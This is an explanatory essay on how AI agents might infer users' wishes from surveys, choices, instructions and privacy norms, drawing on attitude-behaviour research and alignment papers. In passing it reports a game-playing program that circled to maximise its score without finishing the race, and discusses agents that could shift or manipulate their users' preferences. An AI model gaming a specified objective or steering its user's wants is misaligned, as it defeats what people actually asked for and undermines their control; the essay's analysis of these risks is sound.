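# Do People's Survey Answers Predict What They Want an AI Agent to Do for Them?

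## What surveys, choices and instructions measure

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person instead of only answering questions about them. If someone asks for a flight, it can compare fares, fill in the passenger's details and pay. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) names two products, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, that can do all of this without supervision. An agent with that much freedom needs to work out what its user wants, and it might use the user's survey answers, past choices or written instructions to do so.

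Survey answers are easier to collect than choices or instructions. In October 2026 the Sydney market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults about personal AI agents. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reported that 26% would consider using one, 51% would not, and 23% were unsure. Conjointly also asked which of ten everyday tasks people would let an agent do without checking first. Half said none, while a quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, 19% would let it negotiate a lower bill, and only 8% would let it book flights or holidays.

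Suppose an Australian asks an agent to book a flight. If the agent knew only those survey numbers, it should guess that she wants to see the booking before it goes through, since about 92% of respondents did not give agents full freedom with flights. But she already uses an agent, which most of the sample would not consider doing, and people who use agents presumably allow them more. The 8% figure also refers to flights and holidays in general, while she has a specific flight, date and price in mind.

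The broad question and the narrower ones do not even pick out the same people. If the half of the sample who did not answer "none" each chose at least one task, then at least 24% of all respondents chose a task without saying that they would consider an agent. American figures have the same shape. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reported on a survey of 7,675 adults for Channel V Media, a public relations firm that sells companies help with how AI systems describe them. Forty per cent would hand an agent at least one everyday task, yet only 18% called agents a good idea. (The 40% counts anyone who ticked a single box. The most popular task, booking a restaurant, drew 12%.)

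The gap is reversed in a survey of 1,000 Australian online shoppers described in *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout* (Tarre, 2026). In that survey, 63% were interested in trying an agentic shopping tool, but 4% wanted AI assistance when paying. A developer could quote either number as the public's view of AI shopping.

### The terms, applied to one booking

A user might tick "very important" when a questionnaire asks about privacy, then tell an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses that instruction to illustrate how a request can go wrong. The user is the *principal*, the person for whom the agent acts. Each act the agent carries out for her is a *delegated action*. A single booking contains several, including finding her departure city, opening the scan of her passport, sending the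 passport number to the airline, and paying. She may feel differently about each. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who want the flight booked but would rather type in the departure city than have the agent read it from the phone's GPS.

Her answer of "very important" expresses an *attitude*, a general evaluation of a thing. Researchers usually measure attitudes by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "It usually bothers me when online companies ask me for personal information." Psychologists have long found that an attitude predicts an act best when both are equally specific (the compatibility principle). An attitude toward privacy is much less specific than a decision about whether to give a particular airline her passport number today.

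A *value* is a broad aim that a person holds important across situations, such as honesty or thrift. Thrift may be why she asked for the cheapest flight. It can also conflict with her concern for privacy, for instance if an airline offers a lower fare to people who join its loyalty programme and share more data. The fact that she cares about both is not enough for the agent to work out how much data she would share to save a given amount.

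A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants, in a survey answer or a written instruction, while a *revealed preference* is what her choices imply she wants. If she has paid extra three times to avoid a long layover, those bookings imply that she dislikes layovers, even if she has never said so. Choices need interpreting too. If her employer paid for those flights, they reveal little about what she would do with her own money.

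A *vignette* is a short description of an imagined case that a respondent is asked to judge. Wu and colleagues used vignettes because they come closer to delegated actions than a general questionnaire does. They had 203 American participants imagine training a futuristic personal assistant and decide, request by request, which data it could share. Participants could choose to share always, share this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share. In the travel vignettes, the assistant sometimes requested documents such as passport scans from the user's cloud storage. Participants chose "always" for 18% of those requests and "yes, but ask me next time" for 56%. It would have been hard to predict either answer from the traveller's "very important". However, the participants shared no real documents, and people do not always act in a real case as they say they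 would in an imagined one, a difference researchers call hypothetical bias.

A person's stated attitudes can conflict with the behavior they report. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) collected answers from five published studies to test whether language models can simulate individual people's privacy decisions. It includes the record of a respondent aged 18 to 29 who agrees that requests for personal information are bothersome, but also reports often sharing personal identifiers, such as a name or phone number, with chatbots. The second answer is still a self-report, so a log of the conversations would be better evidence of this person's choices.

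Personal preferences also differ from *norms*, a community's shared judgements about what is appropriate. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge messages that most would consider improper to send. In one case, a friend's AI agent was telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent trauma. The participant accepted the general versions of the message and rejected the more detailed ones, whereas an agent that followed only the norm would have blocked them all.

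### What she would do, approve and endorse

"What the user wants" can mean at least three things, and a method that predicts one of them well may do badly on another.

An agent might try to predict what the principal would do herself. To test how well an AI agent does this, Ellis and Huang had 267 subjects choose between pairs of lotteries, then checked how often the agent correctly predicted each subject's choices in a later set. They call this share the *match rate*.

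It might instead predict what she would approve in advance for the agent to do, which is the outcome Wu and colleagues studied. The two can differ even when the act is the same. Guo and colleagues asked 169 participants to judge disclosures of private information, telling some that a person was writing the message and others that an AI agent was. Participants were less willing to accept the sharing of identifying details when the agent did it. So the traveller might readily type her passport number into an airline's website and still not want her agent to do it.

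Or the agent might aim at what she will endorse after seeing the result. Ellis and Huang's flight example shows how this can differ from the other two. The agent buys the cheapest ticket, which is non-refundable and has an extremely long layover. She had approved exactly that, but if she had looked at the fares herself, she would have paid a little more for a shorter trip, and she is annoyed when the confirmation arrives.

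A user has the most information after the agent has acted, but her judgement then also depends on luck, so it doesn't settle what the agent should have done at the time. If the agent books a flight and the fare drops by $200 the next day, she may regret a booking she would have made herself. If it reads her email without permission and happens to find a clash of dates, she may be glad it did.

### Whether a signal predicts, and whether to obey it

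Even if a signal predicts one of these targets, the agent does not necessarily have permission to act on it. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants under 25 chose "always share" for 35% of requests, and those over 55 did so for 25.5%. The traveller's age therefore helps a little in predicting what she would allow, but hardly anyone would accept it as permission.

Past approvals can reflect people's mistakes, even though they seem like better grounds for an agent's decisions than survey answers. Participants in the same study often misjudged which data a task required. When they believed that unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. An agent that predicted those decisions perfectly would repeat the mistake and send the airline data it didn't need.

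An instruction can also be worth following when it doesn't help predict what the person will choose. If the traveller has told her agent to ask before it pays for anything, and has then approved fifty payments in a row, her record predicts with near certainty that she will approve the next one. The instruction adds nothing to that forecast, but it still gives her the decision. An agent that skipped the question because it already knew her answer would take that decision from her, even if it was right about the answer.

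### Scoring a prediction

Studies of attitudes usually report a *correlation*, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one doesn't help predict the other, at least with a straight-line rule. Suppose that half of 100 users call privacy very important, half would refuse to let an agent store their passport number, and the correlation between the two is 0.4. Then 35 of the 50 users who call privacy very important would refuse, as would 15 of the other 50. An agent that predicted each user's choice from their attitude would be right for 70 users, compared with an average of 50 for a coin toss.

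The general rule, when both variables are yes/no and evenly split, is

share correct = 0.5 + *r*/2.

*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1982) introduced this way of displaying correlations so that lay readers could see what a treatment achieved. An *r* of 0.32, for example, corresponds to success rates of 34% without the treatment and 66% with it. Trafimow (2015), in *The intelligibility of r or r^2 as an effect size statistic*, added that *r* equals the percentage of correct predictions above the 50% expected by chance, divided by the 50% left to gain. With a correlation of 0.4, the agent is therefore 40% of the way from guessing at random to predicting perfectly. Many researchers square the correlation, which turns 0.4 into 0.16 and makes the same relationship look much weaker. Trafimow argues that the unsquared figure is easier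 to understand.

All of this assumes even splits, and Trafimow cautions against using the formula when the splits are extremely uneven, as preferences about agents often are. For example, if 90 users in 100 want a confirmation before payment, an agent that assumes everyone does is right 90% of the time. That figure is the *base rate*, the accuracy reached with no information about the individual.

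Guessing the majority's preference for every user is surprisingly hard to beat. Suppose 90 of 100 users want the confirmation, 50 call privacy unimportant, and all 10 exceptions are among those 50. The attitude is then as informative as these splits permit, with a correlation of 0.33. But 40 of the 50 users who call privacy unimportant still want the confirmation, so the best guess for every user is still the majority's preference, and accuracy stays at 90%. Although accuracy doesn't reflect it, the attitude can help the agent decide whom to ask, since a fifth of the users who call privacy unimportant are exceptions and none of the others are.

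Lopsided survey answers cause a similar problem. In a 2026 survey of 1,504 Australian adults by the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, 80% called it essential that outside AI providers keep personal information no longer than necessary. Suppose 100 users answer in the same proportions but split evenly on a particular act. An agent that knows only their survey answers can be right about at most 70 of them, because it has to make the same prediction for all 80 who agreed, and at least 30 of those will differ from it.

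Ellis and Huang's lottery problems had two options each, so random guessing would match 50% of a subject's choices. An AI agent with no information about the subject matched 65%, partly because some lotteries were plainly better than their alternatives. With the subject's written instructions, the agent matched 71%. The instructions therefore account for only six of the 21 percentage points by which the agent beat random guessing.

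Flemings and Annavaram's test used mostly four- and five-point answer scales, where accuracy tends to be lower. The best language model, given a person's stated attitudes and previous experience with AI, predicted 40.4% of their answers correctly. Always guessing the most common answer to each question was correct 48.8% of the time. The comparison somewhat favored this method because it drew on the participants' own answers, none of which the model had seen. The result still suggests that what most people said about a particular disclosure predicted a person's answer better than that person's general attitude to privacy did.

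In Wu and colleagues' data, 5,244 of 7,563 decisions were to share, so a program that always predicted "share" would be 69% accurate. Their model was 66.9% accurate when given users' demographics, experience with AI and privacy concerns but not their past decisions, and 85.1% accurate when given those decisions as well. The data excluded every answer in which the participant wanted to be asked again, which probably made the task easier. Always predicting "share" would get all 2,319 refusals wrong, however, while the model correctly predicted about 69% of them. Accuracy also gives equal weight to sending a passport number against the user's wishes and withholding one needlessly, though the user would probably mind the first much more.

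## Four views on what an assistant should follow

We can't count an agent's mistakes until we decide what it should have aimed at. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible aims that people tend to confuse. The table applies them to the traveller who told her agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington.

| Aim | What the agent does | The traveller's flight |
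|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Buys the cheapest fare, whatever the layover |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Buys a cheap fare but skips absurd routes |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Pays a little more for a shorter trip, as she usually has |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Adds the baggage fees before comparing fares |
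| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Avoids a connection that would leave her without sleep |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | Won't claim a student discount for her if she isn't a student |

Gabriel finds a fault in each of the first five. An agent that follows instructions to the letter can satisfy them in a useless way. For example, a program that had learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles and never finished the race. Intentions are a better guide, but a user may intend something foolish because she lacks a fact, and a fast-moving agent will meet situations she has formed no intention about. Something can also be in her interest when she has no right to it, such as a stolen upgrade. Gabriel ends with values because a moral principle can combine the other aims, for example by leaving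 people free to do as they like unless they harm someone else.

A survey answer, like a past booking, is evidence about an aim. None of the six aims is itself an attitude. People who would rely on surveys mostly want to learn her values, or what she would want after some thought. People who would rely on her record treat revealed preferences as the aim, or as the best guide to the other aims. Some would ask about each act, often to learn what her society considers appropriate. That falls under Gabriel's heading of values, although it may have little to do with what matters to her. Others doubt that she has a settled preference for any of this evidence to reveal.

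### Asking what she cares about

An agent will eventually face a situation that its user never has. Gabriel points out that choices are reliable evidence only about situations people actually encounter, and emergencies are rare but important. Suppose a storm closes the airport where the traveller changes planes, and another airline will give her its last seat if her agent sends proof of a medical condition. She has never made such a choice and left no instruction. If she once said that she would rather lose money and time than let a company see her medical records, the agent at least has a reason to turn down the seat or wake her.

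General answers are also quick to collect. Ten minutes of questions can guide how an agent handles her travel, email and shopping from the first day. Fifty flight bookings take years to build up, and they don't show what she would let an agent tell her employer.

People also do things they would not defend. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values, and warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are those that people have lowered to fit what they can get. A wheelchair user whom airlines have often turned away may have stopped asking for assistance, and an agent that learned from her bookings would then never ask for it. If she were asked how airlines ought to treat passengers, her answer might differ from what her bookings suggest,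 though people can lower their stated expectations too.

*Values* may also outlast the preferences based on them. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, and goals are often only strategies for pursuing some value. The paper criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to work with, and instead defines them as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. An interviewer can then ask the traveller about a choice she made according to her values. If she took the train to Sydney to keep her emissions down, an agent that knows this can compare two flights by their emissions. Knowing only that she prefers trains would not help it choose between them.

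An interview like this is quite different from the agree-or-disagree statements in most surveys, which don't show how much privacy she would give up for a lower fare. A defender of surveys can admit this and still use the answers to set an agent's defaults, or to choose which decisions it should check with her.

### Watching what she chooses

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study what people want without asking them. If someone picks one thing when she could have had another, her choice reveals that she prefers it. This idea can be tested, because someone who picks the first thing when she could afford the second should not pick the second another time when she can still afford the first. For example, if the traveller pays $450 for a short trip when the same screen offers a $400 trip with a long layover, she shouldn't book the longer trip tomorrow at the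 same prices unless something else has changed.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI researchers adopted much of this tradition. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers rewards that would explain it. The program can then help the person obtain those rewards.

This approach is attractive because people can make trade-offs that they can't describe. Few travellers could say what an hour in an airport costs them in dollars. But if this one pays $40 to avoid a layover and refuses to pay $80, her figure for that layover lies somewhere in between. Her choice also cost her something, whereas it is free to tell a survey that comfort matters. (Ellis and Huang tested whether people can convey as much in a written instruction.)

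No one chooses with perfect consistency, so an agent that learns from choices needs a model of error. The most common one in AI research assumes that people choose better options more often, without always choosing the best:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that she picks option c, E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better option.

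Suppose the shorter flight is worth $60 more to her than the longer one, and β is 0.05 per dollar. If the shorter flight costs $40 more, she gains $20 by taking it, and the formula gives a 73% chance that she will. At a surcharge of $60 the chance is 50%, and at $80 it is 27%. An agent that has watched enough bookings can find the surcharge at which she is equally likely to choose either flight, and so infer that the shorter one is worth $60 more to her.

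That works because her errors are random. Suppose instead that the airline with the shorter flight charges $25 for a bag, and she never notices. She still wavers when the advertised difference is $60. An agent that counts the fee puts the difference at $85, concludes that a shorter trip is worth that much to her, and may overpay by up to $25 a flight.

The agent can't learn both the traveller's preferences and her errors from her choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) showed that absurd explanations can fit the same behaviour as sensible ones, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't exclude them. In the formula above, for example, only the product of β and U affects the choice, so changing the sign of both makes no difference. A traveller who likes short trips and usually picks what she likes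 would make the same bookings as one who hates short trips and usually picks what she hates.

Nobody would believe the second story, because of what people know about each other, but nothing in the bookings rules it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would build some of this knowledge into the model by treating many errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. On that assumption, it is more plausible that she overlooked a baggage fee than that she habitually seeks out misery. The model would also give more weight to decisions she thought about longer.

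Even if an agent reads a person's choices correctly, Gabriel sees no clear reason why those choices should have authority. People choose things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction, and some of their preferences are about how other people should live. An advocate of revealed preference can reply that correcting a person's choices requires someone to decide which ones were mistakes, and that she may be safer if the agent just copies them.

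### Judging the act itself

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied privacy to the norms of particular settings, such as medicine or education. She argued that whether it is right to share information depends on who sends it to whom, and on what terms. If so, the user's values and her record may do little to settle whether an assistant should send her passport number.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, sets out the theory more fully. She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A complete norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared (the *transmission principle*).

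When an agent books an international flight, the traveller is the subject, the agent is the sender, the airline is the recipient and the passport number is the information. The condition might be that the airline uses the number only for border checks. Few people would object to that, but nearly everyone would object if the number went to a hotel chain's marketing department or if the airline were free to sell it. In Nissenbaum's terms, the traveller gives up no privacy in the ordinary booking, just as a tenant gives up none by showing a landlord her payslips.

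This gives a specific reason to distrust general questions about privacy. Someone asked "How sensitive is your passport number?" has to imagine who would receive it and under what conditions. Nissenbaum reports that in two large vignette studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, people took account of all five elements. The studies also supported her claim that people can interpret a description differently when some elements are missing. Two people who disagree about how sensitive passport numbers are might therefore agree about every particular use of one.

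An agent that remembers past conversations can easily break such norms. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes how AI memory can carry information from a setting where it belonged, such as health advice, into one where different norms apply. If the traveller asked her agent about recovering from knee surgery, it was appropriate for the agent to know about the surgery, but the airline doesn't need to know about it when the agent later books her an aisle seat. The agent can't withhold everything, because the airline needs her name and passport number. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces a test for agents that work across several applications. Agents pass only if they share what the task requires and withhold what is inappropriate.

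Developers still have to find out what the norms are. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), computer scientists first took them from legislation and later from vignette surveys that measure what a population considers appropriate. The population's judgement may differ from the traveller's, and it isn't obvious which an agent should follow. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that preferences collected from users may miss the collective and ethical side of privacy. Nissenbaum treats a person's consent as one transmission principle among many, and thinks the purpose of a setting can override it. For example, a patient may not want her doctor to report an infectious disease to health officials, but the report protects other people's health.

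The case for overriding the user is weaker when the information is only about her. Guo and colleagues' participants let a friend's agent mention their trauma in general terms, which relaxed a norm meant to protect the participants themselves.

Critics also object that a theory built on norms will approve whatever has become normal. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) gives the example of posting photos online. If everyone does it, it doesn't count as a violation under the theory, even after new software can turn the photos into fake pornography. Nissenbaum does favour established norms by default, since they may reflect a compromise among many interests. But she would give up a norm if an alternative better served the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

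There may be no established norm for AI agents to follow. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), which defends the theory, accepts that norms don't cover every possible flow, so it may be indeterminate whether some flows are appropriate. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent can turn one instruction into actions on several services, which makes the relevant norms hard to identify in advance. For example, it is unclear which norm applies when one person's agent tells another's that its user would accept a lower price.

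Asking users about each act would make up for the lack of norms, but it would take many questions. With only five possibilities for each of Nissenbaum's five elements, users would have 3,125 flows to judge. She suggests holding some elements constant where the setting allows it, as in an app that only friends use. That is harder for an agent that handles someone's travel, health and work. Her theory also covers only information, so the agent would need to ask further questions to learn whether $60 is too much to pay for a shorter flight.

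### Doubting that there is a preference to find

All these methods assume that the traveller wants something before anyone asks her. Two psychologists found a case that puts the assumption in doubt. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
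- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the safer bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

The experimenters asked 173 male students which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they asked the students to imagine owning a ticket for each bet and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. If both questions measure the same preference, the bet a student chose should get the higher price. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but when they did, they put a higher price on the riskier one in 83% of cases. 127 of the 173 students did so every time they chose the safer bet.

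Lichtenstein and Slovic think the two questions prompt different ways of thinking. Someone naming a price starts with the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it down for the risk, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives more weight to the chance of winning. One participant said that his view of a long shot changed when "it wasn't being compared with something."

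This inconsistency could cost a student money. On average, the students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value and the safer bets 7 cents below. A student who did the same with the pair above would price the long shot at $7.50 and the safer bet at $3.88. Someone could sell him the long shot for $7.50, let him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buy that back for $3.88. He would again own neither bet, but he would be $3.62 poorer.

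In a smaller study with real payoffs, the experimenters described a trade like this to some participants. Of the 11 participants they interviewed about their reversals, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the trade, and two refused to change anything.

Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect with experiments designed around thirteen possible objections, including the suspicion that people behave oddly for psychologists. The reversals remained. Later work also found the effect outside gambling. When participants chose between $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment. When asked what immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each, 75% put a higher price on the later one. An agent managing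 someone's savings could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which question it asked.

Slovic cautions against assuming that the choice shows the real preference and the price distorts it. He quotes an old story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best, meaning that people form their preferences as they choose or set a price.

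It is less clear how widely this applies. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets of about equal value, and a person can waver between those while being sure that she doesn't want anyone to sell her passport number. However, reversals persisted when other researchers made the expected values unequal. They disappeared in two later studies in which people traded repeatedly in markets with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has flown every month for ten years may have learned what layovers she prefers in a similar way, but hardly anyone has had that kind of practice in deciding what to let an AI agent disclose.

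### What to follow if preferences are unstable

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model how people form preferences while deciding. In the first of three stages, the traveller evaluates the flights by several standards, such as cost, comfort and privacy. She then weighs those standards against each other, if she can, and finally decides. Her booking history shows only which flights she chose.

Sometimes a person can't work out how two options compare. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy and facing a severe risk of poverty, or moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either option or regard them as equally good, in which case there is no preference for an agent to predict.

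Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, and that it needs to understand the user's preferences to meet those standards. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting hold in another. It helps her make hard choices without making them for her. It may put her values ahead of an immediate request, and it may refuse to harm other people on her behalf. They propose that everyone with a stake in such systems negotiate the details of the standards.

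They argue that developers already do something similar. The people who rate a language model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they would want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the ratings are a snapshot that the model keeps following as its users and the world change.

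This proposal allows some learning from choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include travel planning among the tasks in which people often know how to weigh one consideration against another, and they accept that an agent with a narrow job can learn those weights and act on them. A program that only booked flights could follow the traveller's past bookings. The problem arises when the same agent also answers her email and applies what it learned from her bookings there. Even an assistant that should respect her values needs some way to pick a flight, so it still has to learn those values from surveys, records or questions. The proposal mostly concerns how much authority those signals should have, and leaves open how well each one predicts what she wants.

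In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw a different lesson from the research on constructed preferences. If interaction shapes what people want, an agent that someone uses every day helps create the evidence it learns from. Suppose the traveller's agent always lists the shortest flight first, and she gets used to booking it. After a year her choices show a strong preference for short flights, and the agent predicts them very well. Its match rate would be just as high if she had preferred short flights all along.

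They therefore model her preferences as something that changes along with the world:

(x<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub>, b<sub>t+1</sub>) ~ P(· | x<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, b<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>)

At time t, x is the state of the world, θ is her preferences and b is her beliefs. The agent takes an action a, and m is how it presents information and asks for input, such as the order of flights on her screen. Together these determine how likely each possible next state is, including what she will want next. Her preferences range from passing wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to values, and these layers can conflict.

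Kanwal and Tran would let the agent pursue a user's well-being only within five constraints. It should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences, and she should endorse the result when she looks back. It should limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

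To apply the limit on influence, a developer would need a baseline, a measure of the distance between two sets of preferences, and a maximum distance. Kanwal and Tran leave all three open and acknowledge that each involves moral commitments as well as empirical assumptions. For example, a baseline of no intervention might suit an agent that could manipulate its user, but not one whose user has an addiction and might be better off if her preferences changed. They also think the requirements should grow with an agent's influence, so a program that books a single flight could probably do without most of them.

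### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about facts:

- Does a general attitude carry over to a particular act? The case for surveys depends on it, and Nissenbaum's five elements are a reason to expect that it often won't.
- Are the mistakes in people's choices mostly random? If so, they will average out over many bookings. If people keep making the same mistake, more bookings will only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.
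- Would people who accept an act in a vignette also accept it when the data and the money are real?
- Do preferences about agents settle with practice, as preferences between bets did in repeated markets, or do they go on depending on how the agent asks?

Others are about principle, and would remain even if researchers answered all of those questions:

- Which should an agent follow when the traveller's values, bookings and instructions disagree?
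- Can her community's norms bind an agent that works for her, and does that depend on whether her request affects other people?
- May an agent that is almost certain what she would choose go ahead and choose it? Someone who takes revealed preferences as the aim has little reason to object, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave the hard choices to her.
- How much may an agent change what she wants, if daily use is bound to change it somewhat?

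## Do general attitudes predict particular acts?

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere drove around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Many white Americans were openly hostile to Chinese people at the time, and he expected hotels and restaurants to turn his friends away. Only one of the 251 places they visited turned them away. Six months later he wrote to ask each place, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

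LaPiere reported these results in *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934). They are weak evidence that what people say tells us little about what they will do, although many readers drew that conclusion. The owner who answered the letter may not have been the clerk who handed over the key. The clerk had met two well-dressed people who spoke good English, often with LaPiere, who was white, nearby, whereas the owner had only the words "members of the Chinese race" to go on. LaPiere tried to reduce his own influence by seeing to the car while his friends asked for a room. Nearly half the places never replied, but that can't explain the result, because at least 117 of the places that refused by letter had already served the couple.

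The study also couldn't have shown whether attitudes predict who will refuse. Since 250 of the 251 places served the couple, guessing that every place would serve them would have been wrong only once, and no questionnaire could do noticeably better. LaPiere found that people were less hostile in person than on paper, but not whether the most prejudiced owners were the most likely to refuse. Evidence on that question would be closer to what is needed for an agent to treat one user differently from another.

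The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that the answers and the acts were consistent. It is easier to refuse someone by letter than to their face, so a mildly prejudiced owner might refuse the couple by letter but accept them in person. Only an owner who accepted them by letter and refused them at the desk would have contradicted himself. By the same reasoning, a traveller might say in a survey that she would never let an agent pay for anything, then press "allow" when her own agent asks at the checkout, because refusing there means getting up to find her card, while refusing in the survey took no effort.

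Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that most readers have misunderstood LaPiere. He regarded an attitude as a tendency to act, so for him the visits revealed the true attitudes and the letters showed how badly a questionnaire could measure them. Attitudes defined this way almost have to predict behaviour, but we still have to ask whether survey answers do.

Allan Wicker collected better evidence in *Attitudes versus Actions* (1969), a review of more than 40 studies that had measured both the attitudes and the behaviour of the same people. The correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. In one study, Stephen Corey (1937) secretly marked his students' tests before letting them mark their own, to see who changed their answers. The correlation between the students' attitudes to cheating and how much they cheated was only 0.02. Their preparation for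 the test mattered far more. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or slightly related to behaviour than closely related to it, and in 1971 he suggested that psychologists might do well to abandon the concept of attitudes.

### Matching the question to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977) that many of these studies had asked about one thing and observed another. An act has four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. A survey question can specify all four or leave some open. The compatibility principle is that answers predict an act better the more closely the question matches it on these elements.

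LaPiere's letter and his visits involved roughly the same action, accepting guests, but different targets. LaPiere asked in the letter about a whole ethnic group, while the clerk had to decide about two people. The letter also didn't specify the context or the time. Questions about privacy can be even further from the act. "How important is privacy to you?" doesn't specify an action, target, context or time. When an agent sends the traveller's passport number to an airline, the action is sending, the target is that number, the context is an international booking and the time is today.

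Ajzen and Fishbein sorted 142 reported relations between attitudes and behaviour by how well the measures matched, mainly on action and target. Of the 27 relations with a poor match, 26 were not statistically significant, while 35 of the 44 with a good match had a correlation of at least 0.40. The difference is large, but they had a theory to defend and were sorting published results, so they could have classified doubtful cases in its favour.

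Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard ran a cleaner test in *Variables That Moderate the Attitude-Behavior Relation* (1979). They asked 244 women four questions of increasing specificity, then found out over the next two years which of them used the contraceptive pill. The same women answered every question, so the result can't be due to differences between samples. The last column uses the rule from the first section to convert each correlation, as if half the women had used the pill and half had favourable attitudes.

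| Attitude toward | Correlation with using the pill | Correct predictions per 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 | 54 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 | 66 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 | 76 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 | 79 |

A woman's view of birth control in general barely predicted whether she would take the pill. Asking about the pill specifically improved the prediction a great deal, and so did asking about using it herself, since a woman can approve of the pill for other people and have no reason to take it. Adding a time frame to the question made much less difference, perhaps because most women already had the near future in mind.

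If a question is specific enough, it amounts to asking people what they are going to do, so it is no surprise that their answers are informative. The principle is still useful to someone designing an agent, because it shows how much accuracy a broader question loses. The pill study suggests that asking about a type of act, such as letting an agent book flights, could recover much of that accuracy without asking about each booking.

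### One attitude and many acts

If narrow attitudes predict narrow acts, broad attitudes should predict broad patterns of behaviour. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman tested this in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure* (1976). They measured how much 44 residents of a New England town cared about the environment, then gave them 14 chances to act on that concern over the following months. Residents could sign or circulate petitions, pick up litter, bring a friend along to help, and put out recycling each week for eight weeks.

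The residents' attitudes had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the individual acts. When Weigel and Newman combined all 14 acts into one score, the correlation rose to 0.62.

Combining acts helps because each one depends partly on accidents. Someone who cares about the environment may miss a litter collection because her child is ill, or forget the recycling one week. These accidents tend to cancel out over many acts, while her concern for the environment affects all of them. If *n* acts each have a correlation of *r* with the attitude and *c* with each other, and all count equally, the correlation between the attitude and their total is

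*r*<sub>total</sub> = *nr* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*c*).

With 14 acts, *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, this gives 0.59, close to what Weigel and Newman found, even though no single act is any easier to predict.

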